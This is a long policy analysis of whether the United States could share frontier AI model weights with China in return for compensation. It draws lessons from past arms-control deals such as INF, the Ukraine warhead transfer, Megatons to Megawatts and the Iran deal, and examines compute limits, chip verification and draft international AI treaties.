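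At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the outline of an INF deal. Each country would keep 100 warheads on its longer-range INF missiles, none of them in Europe. But Gorbachev would sign the deal only as part of a single package that also confined American SDI research to the laboratory. *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian), which Reagan issued afterwards, calls the package a major step backward and says it was meant to kill SDI.

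The link was keeping the Soviet Union from getting a treaty without stopping SDI. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) summarises a conversation in early 1987 in which a group of American visitors, including Kissinger, told Soviet officials that the Soviet Union would make no further progress with a package. At a Politburo meeting on 26 February, Gromyko suggested taking the Soviet SS-20 missiles out of the package, though he called this a step backwards, according to notes in the National Security Archive.

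Gorbachev announced the change two days later. In a statement on 3 March, Reagan said it removed "a serious obstacle" (Reagan Library, 1987). According to the State Department's *Milestones*, the last major obstacle was getting the approval of NATO's foreign ministers, which came that summer. The Soviet Union also gave up the Oka, one of its most advanced missiles (Savranskaya and Blanton, *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*).

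Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. Over the next three and a half years, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

The INF talks are a clear example of Sebenius's warning that an added issue can eliminate the bargaining range. Both countries wanted the missile cuts, but Reagan valued SDI more, so no package that limited SDI could satisfy him. The link to missile defence also blocked a deal on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union dropped that link in September 1989, and the two countries signed the START treaty in July 1991. The deteriorating Soviet economy gave Gorbachev another reason to settle in these years, so delinking doesn't fully explain the agreements.

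### Reactor fuel and assurances for Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, giving it the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. Russia and the United States both wanted them moved to Russia. Pifer (2011), a diplomat, writes in *The Trilateral Process* that Ukraine asked in exchange for protection against attack, the commercial value of the uranium in the warheads, and help with the cost of destroying missiles and bombers.

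The three presidents signed a deal in Moscow in January 1994. Its annex, in the National Security Archive's *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), set out the first exchange. Within ten months, Russia would supply reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads. The two countries then agreed on monthly schedules for the rest. Ukrainian observers could watch Russia dismantle the warheads.

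Russia's atomic ministry couldn't afford to make the fuel in advance, so the United States lent it the money, which Russia repaid in uranium. The annex promised $60 million, and *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie, 2004) puts the whole advance at $160 million. The United States also promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling missiles and bombers, and by March it planned to spend about twice as much (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1994).

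The presidents put two of the promises in private letters. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, agreed to send all the warheads by 1 June 1996 but feared his parliament's reaction to the date. Russia agreed to pay for the uranium in the smaller, tactical warheads that had left Ukraine in 1992, but didn't want other former Soviet republics to ask for the same. It paid by writing off $400–520 million of Ukraine's energy debt. Few people knew about these concessions, so they survived, unlike the Soviet promise on emigration.

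Ukraine had given up the tactical warheads without payment, but it could still demand compensation two years later because it held the strategic ones. In May 1996 another dispute about the write-off threatened to stop the last transfers, but the two governments settled it. The final trains left on 31 May, after which Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold.

In the remaining part of the package, the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. The American negotiators avoided the word "guarantee" because it might imply that the United States would fight. Ukrainian and Russian each use one word for both "guarantee" and "assurance", so the Americans had both delegations confirm on the record that the word meant only "assurance" in the memorandum.

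In January 2014, Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* described the 1994 deal as a success for all three countries, though it mentioned that Russia had used trade sanctions against Ukraine the year before. About six weeks later, Russian troops began to seize Crimea. Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov declined to attend a consultation in Paris, and in 2016 he claimed that the Budapest Memorandum contained only a promise not to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *Mr. Lavrov, Russia, and the Budapest Memorandum* (2016) rightly calls this false. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

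Pifer argues in *Budapest Memorandum Myths* (2024), published by Stanford's CISAC, that the United States and Britain kept their promises. They had told Ukraine they would not send troops, and American aid had passed $100 billion by 2024. Leonid Kuchma, who signed for Ukraine, told Averre (2026), in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can’t Make Same Mistake with Putin*, that he had to rely on faith in the international order. He thinks any new agreement should specify exactly who does what in each situation.

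Ukraine might not have been able to keep a working arsenal, because the warheads had a short shelf life and Russia had most of the plants that maintained them. But Ukraine sent its most powerful asset to the country it feared most, so this deal resembles the sale of AI to a rival more closely than the other deals do. The fuel and debt relief paid for the uranium. Only the security assurances addressed Ukraine's loss of power relative to Russia, and Russia had the most reason to break them.

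### Buying Russian weapons uranium

The United States also bought uranium from Russia's own warheads. In February 1993, Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and sell it over 20 years as fuel for American power stations. Russia expected to receive about $12 billion, according to *Implications of the U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

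The buyer was USEC, at first a government corporation. It paid for each shipment within 60 days of receiving it, but only for the enrichment work, which made up about two-thirds of the fuel's value. Russia would receive the rest, the value of the natural uranium in the fuel, only when somebody used or bought that uranium, and American trade restrictions made it almost impossible to sell.

Russia halted deliveries three times because it could not sell this uranium. A dispute over shipping cylinders and a Swiss company's legal claim caused two more delays. By the end of 1999 Russia had diluted about 80 per cent of the planned amount.

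| Year | Planned (tonnes of weapons uranium) | Diluted (tonnes) | Paid for enrichment ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 10 | 6.1 | 92 |
| 1996 | 12 | 12.0 | 182 |
| 1997 | 18 | 13.4 | 206 |
| 1998 | 24 | 19.1 | 300 |
| 1999 | 30 | 24.3 | 381 |

The two governments repaired the deal by changing who bought the natural uranium. The United States paid $157 million for the uranium from the first two years. In 1998 Congress approved up to $325 million for uranium from the next two years, and in March 1999 a group of Western companies signed a contract for later supplies, according to the Energy Department's timeline, *HEU Agreement*. The last shipment left for USEC's plant in December 2013. USEC's *Final Megatons to Megawatts Shipment Completes Historic Program* (2013) reports that Russia had by then diluted all 500 tonnes, the equivalent of 20,000 warheads.

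The purchase lasted because neither side could gain much by cheating on a single shipment and because each came to depend on the other. Timbie reports that by the early 2000s the Russian material supplied 45 per cent of the American market for reactor fuel.

Verification was weaker. In 2000, GAO found that American officials still had no access to the plants where Russia dismantled its warheads. They could confirm that Russia was diluting uranium but could not verify that all of it came from weapons.

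### Oil and reactors for North Korea

North Korea's nuclear deal of October 1994 also exchanged goods for restraint. The country had a small reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium at Yongbyon, and it was building larger reactors. The text in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), circulated by the UN's nuclear inspectorate, arranged the main steps in this order:

1. North Korea would freeze these facilities within a month and let inspectors monitor the freeze.
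2. The United States would arrange oil deliveries, starting within three months and rising to 500,000 tons a year.
3. An international consortium would build a large part of two new power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material.
4. North Korea would then open all its nuclear material to inspection, before the consortium delivered the key nuclear components.
5. North Korea would finish dismantling its old reactors when the new ones were complete, with 2003 as the target date.

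South Korea and Japan agreed to pay nearly all of the reactors' estimated $4.6 billion cost. The United States took responsibility for the oil. Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress that the oil would cost the United States $20–30 million a year, because other countries would pay the rest. They contributed much less than he expected.

By July 1998, nine months into the delivery year, the consortium had supplied only 152,000 tons and was tens of millions of dollars in debt. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998) records senators' alarm that North Korea had responded by starting maintenance work at the frozen plutonium plant. American spending on the consortium rose from $25 million in 1997 to $90.5 million in 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). The reactors were even further behind schedule, and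 in November 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that they would probably not be ready until well after 2010.

That same month the consortium, KEDO, suspended the oil deliveries after reports that North Korea had a secret uranium-enrichment programme, according to its website. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and restarted Yongbyon. The consortium formally ended the reactor project in May 2006, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb that October.

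The oil and the unfinished reactors secured an eight-year freeze on plutonium production at Yongbyon, but the plutonium already in the spent fuel stayed in North Korea under seal. In April 2003 North Korea claimed it had almost finished reprocessing 8,000 of the spent fuel rods (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Putting off the most important steps had protected both sides from being cheated, but it also let North Korea abandon the deal while still holding the plutonium.

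### Sanctions relief for Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. Iran had to act first. It cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and shipped roughly 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in exchange for natural uranium. The other countries lifted their nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps.

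President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. IranAir had received three of the 100 Airbus jets it had ordered when the US Treasury cancelled the export licences. European governments stayed in the deal, but many European companies left Iran rather than risk losing access to the American market.

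Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in stages. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, against the deal's limit of 3.67. Iran had kept its knowledge and some of its centrifuges, so it could take back much of its concession, as the United States had done. The deal also let any party restore UN sanctions if Iran broke the terms, and Britain, France and Germany did so in September 2025.

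### Whether goods are safer than promises

These cases suggest that material goods delivered in instalments are safer than assurances or sanctions relief. Ukraine received its fuel and Russia sold all 500 tonnes of its uranium, but the assurances to Ukraine and the sanctions relief for Iran both failed. Unlike sanctions relief, which a government can revoke with a signature, fuel can't be taken back once a reactor has burned it.

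North Korea is the main counterexample to this pattern, because the oil arrived late and the reactors never arrived. Iran's airliners were also to be delivered on a schedule, but Iran received only three. Even the uranium purchase would probably have collapsed if the United States had not found extra money when Russia stopped deliveries.

Some of the contrast also comes from how long each promise had to last. Ukraine needed the fuel deliveries to continue for a little over two years, but it needed the assurances to hold indefinitely. Russia invaded in 2014, more than 19 years after signing the memorandum. If the fuel contract had run that long, a government hostile to Ukraine might have stopped the deliveries too.

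Each side's ability to keep withholding something the other wanted explains the results better than the type of benefit does. Russia and Ukraine kept exchanging fuel and warheads while each still wanted the other's next shipment. The assurances to Ukraine had to hold after it had delivered all its warheads. The United States could restore its sanctions on Iran while much of Iran's concession was still in place, and it expected to gain from the extra pressure.

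A state that transfers AI model weights in return for future payments would be in Ukraine's position after its last warheads had left for Russia. Monthly access to a model in exchange for monthly payments would be closer to the uranium purchase. But six or seven cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and all come from talks that produced an agreement, except for the trade deal that the Soviet Union rejected.

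### The second bargain at home

Several of these agreements failed or nearly failed because of opposition within one of the countries. The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of this problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Negotiators play a two-level game, bargaining with a foreign government at one level and with the people whose approval they need at the other. Putnam calls the set of agreements those people would accept the win-set. The two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

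A small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it can also strengthen a negotiator, who can tell the other side that the legislature will accept nothing less. The legislature may then reject even the best terms on offer. Putnam distinguishes deliberate cheating from involuntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it can't get the promise approved. Kissinger negotiated lower tariffs in good faith, but Congress would not grant them on the terms he had agreed.

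In Putnam's approach, a side payment's total value to the country matters less than its effect on the groups whose votes or consent decide the outcome. Suppose exporters would gain 12 units from an agreement and the armed forces would lose 4. The country would gain 8 overall. But if the armed forces can block the deal, a concession worth 4 to them would save it, while another 5 units for exporters would not.

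In *Managing Domestic Differences in International Negotiations* (1992), Frederick Mayer calls this kind of compensation an internal side payment because a government makes it to a group within its own country. It can win over a faction that would otherwise block a deal, even when the foreign government offers nothing more.

The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, feared that the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water would let the Soviet Union catch up. They made their support conditional on four safeguards: an ambitious programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better means of detecting Soviet violations. President John F. Kennedy promised all four, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Most American nuclear tests took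 place after 1963, underground. The treaty reduced fallout, but the side payments that won the military's consent meant that it did little to slow the development of weapons.

The uranium purchase also required a concession to make it acceptable within the United States. America's uranium mining industry had fewer than 1,200 workers, but it could use trade law to keep the Russian uranium out. In 1996 Congress gave the industry time to adjust by limiting sales of the natural uranium to about 4 per cent of the American market in 1998 and letting the quota rise to 37 per cent by 2009, as Timbie describes. This satisfied the producers but made the deal worse for Russia, because the small early quotas were one reason it could not sell its uranium and halted deliveries.

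President Barack Obama largely avoided the second bargain in the Iran deal. He treated the deal as a political commitment, so it did not need the two-thirds Senate majority that a treaty requires. Most senators opposed it but didn't have enough votes to block it. Making the deal a political commitment made it possible in 2015 and also made it easier for his successor to leave.

An American president who wanted to share AI with China would probably have to offer the armed forces and the AI companies something like Kennedy's safeguards, such as more money for military AI or domestic data centres. These measures would win support and help restore the American lead, so they could reduce the compensation China had to provide. But China would see the deal strengthening its rival, and might demand more access to AI or offer less for it.

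## Whether compute limits and inspections can hold the gap steady

If the United States gave China the weights of its best model, both countries could use the same software, but the United States would have far more chips to run it on. An agreed limit on China's compute could preserve that advantage, or even widen it enough to make up for the lost lead in models. But the limit would do little unless American officials could check that China kept to it.

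### What fewer chips would mean for a shared model

A country's compute determines how many copies of a model it can run at once, how fast they work, and how many experiments its researchers can run to improve the model.

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the chip-tracking research group Epoch AI, reports that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The United States therefore has about 7.2 times as much as China.

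If both countries had the same weights and set aside the same share of their chips for research, the United States could run 720,000 copies of the model as AI researchers for every 100,000 in China. If testing a new training method took all of China's research chips for a month, the United States could test seven methods in that month. The United States would therefore probably build the better successor, even though both countries had the same model on the day of the transfer.

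Seven times as many copies would bring less than seven times the progress. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell warns that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results may hold back even millions of AI researchers. If research speed rose with the square root of the number of copies, for example, the American copies' combined research would go only 2.7 times as fast.

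The ratio is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner and attributes just over 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025 to Chinese companies. That count excludes smuggled chips and the foreign computing time that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI separately estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, though the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's compute.

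### How tight the limit would have to be

The two governments could limit China to a fixed amount of compute or to a fixed fraction of American compute, but only the fraction would hold the ratio of American to Chinese compute steady. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If American compute kept growing at that rate while China's stood still, the ratio would rise from 7.2 to almost 19 after one year and 49 after two.

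A steady compute ratio would still not compensate the United States for losing its lead in models. To do that, the limit would have to push China's compute below the level it would otherwise have reached. The size of that cut can be roughly estimated by converting the American lead of about seven months into compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year. Seven months of such progress is equivalent to having 10^(7/12), or 3.8, times as much compute. To cancel the benefit, China would have to cut its compute by the same factor, from 10 per cent of the world total to about 2.6 per cent.

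Ho's 80 per cent interval runs from twofold to 50-fold a year. At the low end, China's share would have to fall by a third, to 6.7 per cent, and at the high end by nine-tenths, to 1 per cent. The conversion is also crude because a model's weights do not come with the methods used to train it, and because China could use the model for many things besides building its successor.

When the United States values a Chinese promise to limit compute, it should also count only the compute that China would otherwise have obtained. A promise not to use chips that China can neither buy nor make would be worth almost nothing. American export controls, including limits on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, already restrict China without any promise from Beijing. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent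 by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

A compute limit tight enough to matter would be hard for China to accept. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, Friedman argues that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American advantage as "technologically enforced containment". Washington would find it equally hard to accept a deal that let China catch up.

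A limit on calculations per second alone would miss much of the growth in the number of AI agents a country can run. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI, whose measure of agent capacity also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

### How better algorithms weaken the limit

Under a fixed compute limit, a country can still do more with its chips each year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, point out that if compute can't grow, the efficiency of running models sets the limit on AI labour. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes their estimate that this efficiency roughly triples each year. At that rate, chips that run 100,000 copies of a model today could run 900,000 copies of an equally capable one in two years.

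Training a model to a given capability also takes less compute over time. The next table shows how long a country with a seventh of American compute would need before it could train the models the United States can train today. The estimates come from Ho and from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

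| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Months to catch up with today's American level |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 34 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 10 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 9 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50-fold | 6 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 6 |

All these figures are based on little data. Ho warns that developers rarely publish how much compute they use, and reports a criticism that one of his earlier estimates could be up to nine times too fast.

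A limit on compute therefore can't keep China below a fixed level of capability for long. It is better at preserving the gap, because the United States can use better algorithms too. If both countries' chips become ten times as productive, the ratio between them is still 7.2.

Some improvements even favour the country with more chips. Ho describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs, but 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

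The shared model could weaken the effect of compute limits, because China could use distillation to train new models from it with less compute. Ho cites an early example in which developers made a smaller version of the language model BERT that kept 97 per cent of its capabilities and used 3 per cent of the original training compute. A recipient with few chips would benefit most from distillation.

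### Terms that stop short of handing everything over

Instead of refusing to share or sending its best weights, a state could set terms that reduce what the recipient gains. Each of these terms would also reduce the compensation the recipient is willing to offer.

| Term | What it protects | What it costs the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| An older model | The newest capabilities | Months of progress |
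| A narrower model, for medicine for example | General research and military uses | Most of the model's other uses |
| Hosted access instead of weights | The weights, and the power to filter or refuse requests | Privacy and independence, since a rival handles every request |
| Caps on speed and volume | The sharing state's advantage in large-scale research | The ability to run many copies or finish large projects quickly |
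| Chips that can only run models | The lead in training | The ability to build its own successor on those chips |
| The right to cut off access | The means of enforcing later payments | Security of supply |

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that the best model with freely downloadable weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six or seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. If other skills follow the same pattern, offering China an American model more than about seven months old would give it little that it doesn't already have.

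If the shared model is hosted in American data centres, the provider can count China's requests and limit their rate without sending inspectors there. But China could still use its own chips to work on its own models, and could use the hosted model to help.

China would give up less under a limit on research compute than under a limit on all its chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has suggested requiring companies to spend 80 per cent of their compute on serving customers and 20 per cent on research, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). If China accepted such a rule and the United States used half its chips for research, the American advantage in research compute would be 18 to 1. Chinese businesses could still use most of the country's chips. But inspectors would have to know what the chips were being used for, as well as how many there were.

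Hardware could help enforce limits on AI training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text, so each group can still answer users' questions. Large training runs would become inefficient because they need to exchange far more data between groups. This design would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

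### How inspectors could check compliance

Inspectors would have to confirm that China used its declared chips as agreed and that it had no large undeclared stock. A method for one task may not help with the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), for example, proposes a way to produce reliable evidence of what a group of chips has done, but does not address how to find undeclared chips.

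Inspections would start with a register of chips. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so officials could record each chip when it is made and track it to a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips this way would be more reliable than looking for secret data centres. Inspectors could then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

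Inspectors could check how the chips are used by asking the operator for a log of the chips' computations and repeating a sample of them in a data centre that both countries trust. Alternatively, a secure processor attached to each chip could compare the chip's memory with the log.

| Method | Readiness | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Usable now | Inspectors get into the data centres |
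| Chips that report their own location | Needs new chips or an added processor | Nobody can tamper with the chip's secret key |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test one version | Both countries trust the design |
| Repeating a sample of the work | Needs a new facility | Both countries trust the facility with their secrets |

These judgements come from Scher and Thiergart, who add that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. Harack is similarly hopeful about data centres in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, he finds that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing special-purpose hardware. He expects verification to be much less successful for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where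 governments would resist detailed checks. A promise to keep a shared model out of China's weapons would therefore be much harder to verify than a limit on its data centres.

Some newer verification designs exist only on paper. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes a request for critics to find faults in its proposal before anyone tries it in a laboratory. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures.

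### Cost and coverage

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The summary by Rodriguez and Cox puts the first set of verification hardware at less than $10 billion and the extra cost of each new data centre at 0.1 to 1 per cent. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure for chips with built-in security, 5 per cent of the chip's cost. They suggest that this might rise to 10 per cent if each side supplied its own security processor because it did not trust the other's. These are planning figures for equipment that nobody has yet installed on a large scale.

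Aarne and Petrie also propose that inspectors take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a manufacturer had compromised 1,000 of them, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. With 5,000, the chance would exceed 99 per cent. Random testing is therefore good at catching violations large enough to affect a compute limit, but could easily miss a single compromised device, which might be enough to leak a model's weights.

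Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. Plan A aims to track 98.5 per cent of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The plan assumes that the technology would take one or two years to develop and that compute would remain trackable for about ten years.

The remaining 1.5 per cent could still be a large amount for China. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000. If all of it were in China, it would add about 15 per cent to the country's compute and reduce the American advantage from 7.2 times to 6.3 times. That would hardly change the balance between the countries, but it might be enough for a secret research project.

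Locating 98.5 per cent of the world's chips would also be difficult. If 660,000 H100-equivalents did reach China illegally, they already make up more than 3 per cent of the world total. Inspectors would have to find over half of them even if they had located every other chip.

How widely inspectors would have to search depends on the agreement. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the strictest draft, would require any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspection on this scale could leak sensitive information.

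### When inspection itself is a threat

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom limit their weapons partly because inspectors would also see things that could help their own government win a war, so states often refuse to let them in. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain the lack of agreements, the paper argues, because a state could prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

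In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret while the other monitors it. The first state keeps its promise only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλD − e

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value that the deal saves the two states and that a cheating state would lose. D is how much better off the cheating state would be after arming than after being punished, e is the cost of the attempt, and δ is the discount factor. With illustrative values of S = 2, D = 6, e = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, monitoring must catch 19 per cent of attempts if λ is 0.1 and 82 per cent if λ is 0.3. A state that can break its promise quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring. This is a problem for AI because a country with hidden chips could start using a copied model at once.

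Inspection must also leave the inspected state safe. If it reveals too much, the monitoring state may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. The two states can't make a deal if any inspection that reveals enough to satisfy one would leave the other unsafe.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Saddam's obstruction as proof that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

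Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them, so nobody needed inspectors. Civilian and military aircraft were hard to tell apart. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material were, and France might then have stopped relying on British protection.

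During the Cold War, satellites let the superpowers count missile silos without entering each other's territory. The smaller missiles covered by the INF Treaty were mobile, so inspectors had to go in. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. American negotiators later devised a sensor, placed at the exit of a missile factory, that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

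Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. The figure shows how important the cases are, but it does not measure how much of that spending safer inspections would have prevented. In a later book, Vaynman argues that social unrest and changes of leadership can also lead states that expected deception to take a chance on intensive verification.

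The theory implies that limits on the number of AI chips would work better than limits on their use. Large data centres are more like battleships, because outsiders can already estimate their size. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. The work inside is more like interwar aviation, because the same chips can switch from serving shoppers to helping design weapons within a day. Inspectors who watched that work closely might also see military projects, customers' data and the methods behind China's own models.

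Privacy-preserving checks could serve the same purpose as the sensor at the missile factory. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could report how much compute a training run used, or let outsiders test a model, without giving anyone access to its weights. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough for this against a powerful state. Even if the checks worked perfectly, Washington would have a list of China's largest data centres, which it could also use to choose targets.

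Coe and Vaynman's hopeful conclusion about inspection does not carry over to shared weights. They show that if inspection exposed no military secrets, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Even a state that responded slowly to cheating would be no worse off than without the deal. But a state that has handed over a model's weights has already lost something that detection cannot restore. In Gan's model, it must also catch a violation before its response window closes.

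### Whether inspection rights are a payment

The value of inspections depends on what else is in the deal. Suppose the United States loses 2 units of value from sharing a model if China respects the compute limit and 10 if it doesn't, and China pays 5 in compensation. If American officials think China is only 50 per cent likely to comply, they expect to lose 6 and will refuse. If inspections raise that likelihood to 90 per cent, the expected loss falls to 2.8 and the deal is worth making. Without the payment, the United States would refuse even with inspections, because it would still expect to lose 2.8.

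Inspections could themselves compensate the United States for sharing AI if they gave it useful intelligence about Chinese AI. If the US government knew how many chips China had and what they were used for, it could stop spending money to guard against dangers that didn't exist. But this is the information China would be most afraid to reveal, and privacy-preserving checks would deliberately withhold much of it. That would make inspections safer for China but less useful to the United States as intelligence. Verification rights that a rival could accept are therefore mainly a condition for other side payments.

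## What draft AI agreements offer in exchange

Most draft AI agreements offer a rival access to AI, and in return the leading state gets restraint or a say in how other countries develop AI. The United States would give up some of its lead and be compensated mostly with safety. Whether that is enough depends partly on how much of its lead it gives up and whether it could regain it if the agreement failed.

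### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* proposes a coalition of states, probably led by the United States. Members would regulate AI safety at home and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Because regulation is costly, the coalition would compensate those who accept it by sharing some of the gains from AI.

Draft AI agreements offer benefit sharing, which gives another country gains from AI without much changing the balance of power. The gains could be money, new medicines or monitored use of an older model. A state shares power, which does change the balance, if it hands over the weights of its best model or gives another government a veto over how it develops its next one. The distinction is not sharp, because a country that receives enough money can spend it on chips.

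Benefit sharing could work well for countries with no advanced AI of their own. They give up little by joining, so a modest benefit can make membership worthwhile, but China would have to give up much more.

Suppose China would lose 2 units by stopping its most advanced AI work, and the United States would gain 10. This reverses the roles in the earlier bargaining example. If China's sensitivity to the gap between the two countries (k) were 1, benefits that left relative power unchanged would have to be three times as large as compensation that narrowed the gap. If k were 4, they would have to be nine times as large. The United States could hardly transfer that much without making China more powerful, so benefits small enough to leave power unchanged are probably too small to persuade a rival to stop, unless it already wants to for its own reasons.

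Paying for restraint also gives a country that expects compensation a reason to speed up first, since a more advanced programme is worth more in the negotiations. And recipients can use the benefits to become more powerful. The American Atoms for Peace programme, which shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s, may have helped some countries towards nuclear weapons.

### Joint laboratories

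Some proposals would share power by moving the most advanced work into an international laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023, most of which would regulate any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Several would add a second, higher limit, above which only an international institution could develop AI. Under these, a state would give up its own most advanced programme in exchange for a share in a common one.

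A commentary published by LawAI proposes OpenSeek, a laboratory run jointly by the United States and China. Both governments would direct their AI investment to it. The laboratory would build one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions, and each country would get roughly half of the compute for running the models.

The equal split would be a large American concession. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so if the laboratory held most of both countries' chips, China's share would rise from about an eighth of the total to a half. The money and researchers China contributed would have to be worth that much to the United States. If each government kept a copy of its own version, neither could take back the other's copy after a quarrel.

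### A treaty that stops both countries

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would stop the AI race instead of sharing its results. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations. Several existing models exceeded that limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that used about four times as much. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also ban research aimed at more capable general AI, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limit ineffective.

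Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Countries could keep using existing models after the treaty took effect, so the United States would keep its lead at first but could no longer extend it. The treaty includes no payment for this. It also wouldn't open American models to China, because a party would need the owner's agreement to gain access to a model it hadn't trained.

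The United States would get China's restraint. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should persuade both governments to stop.

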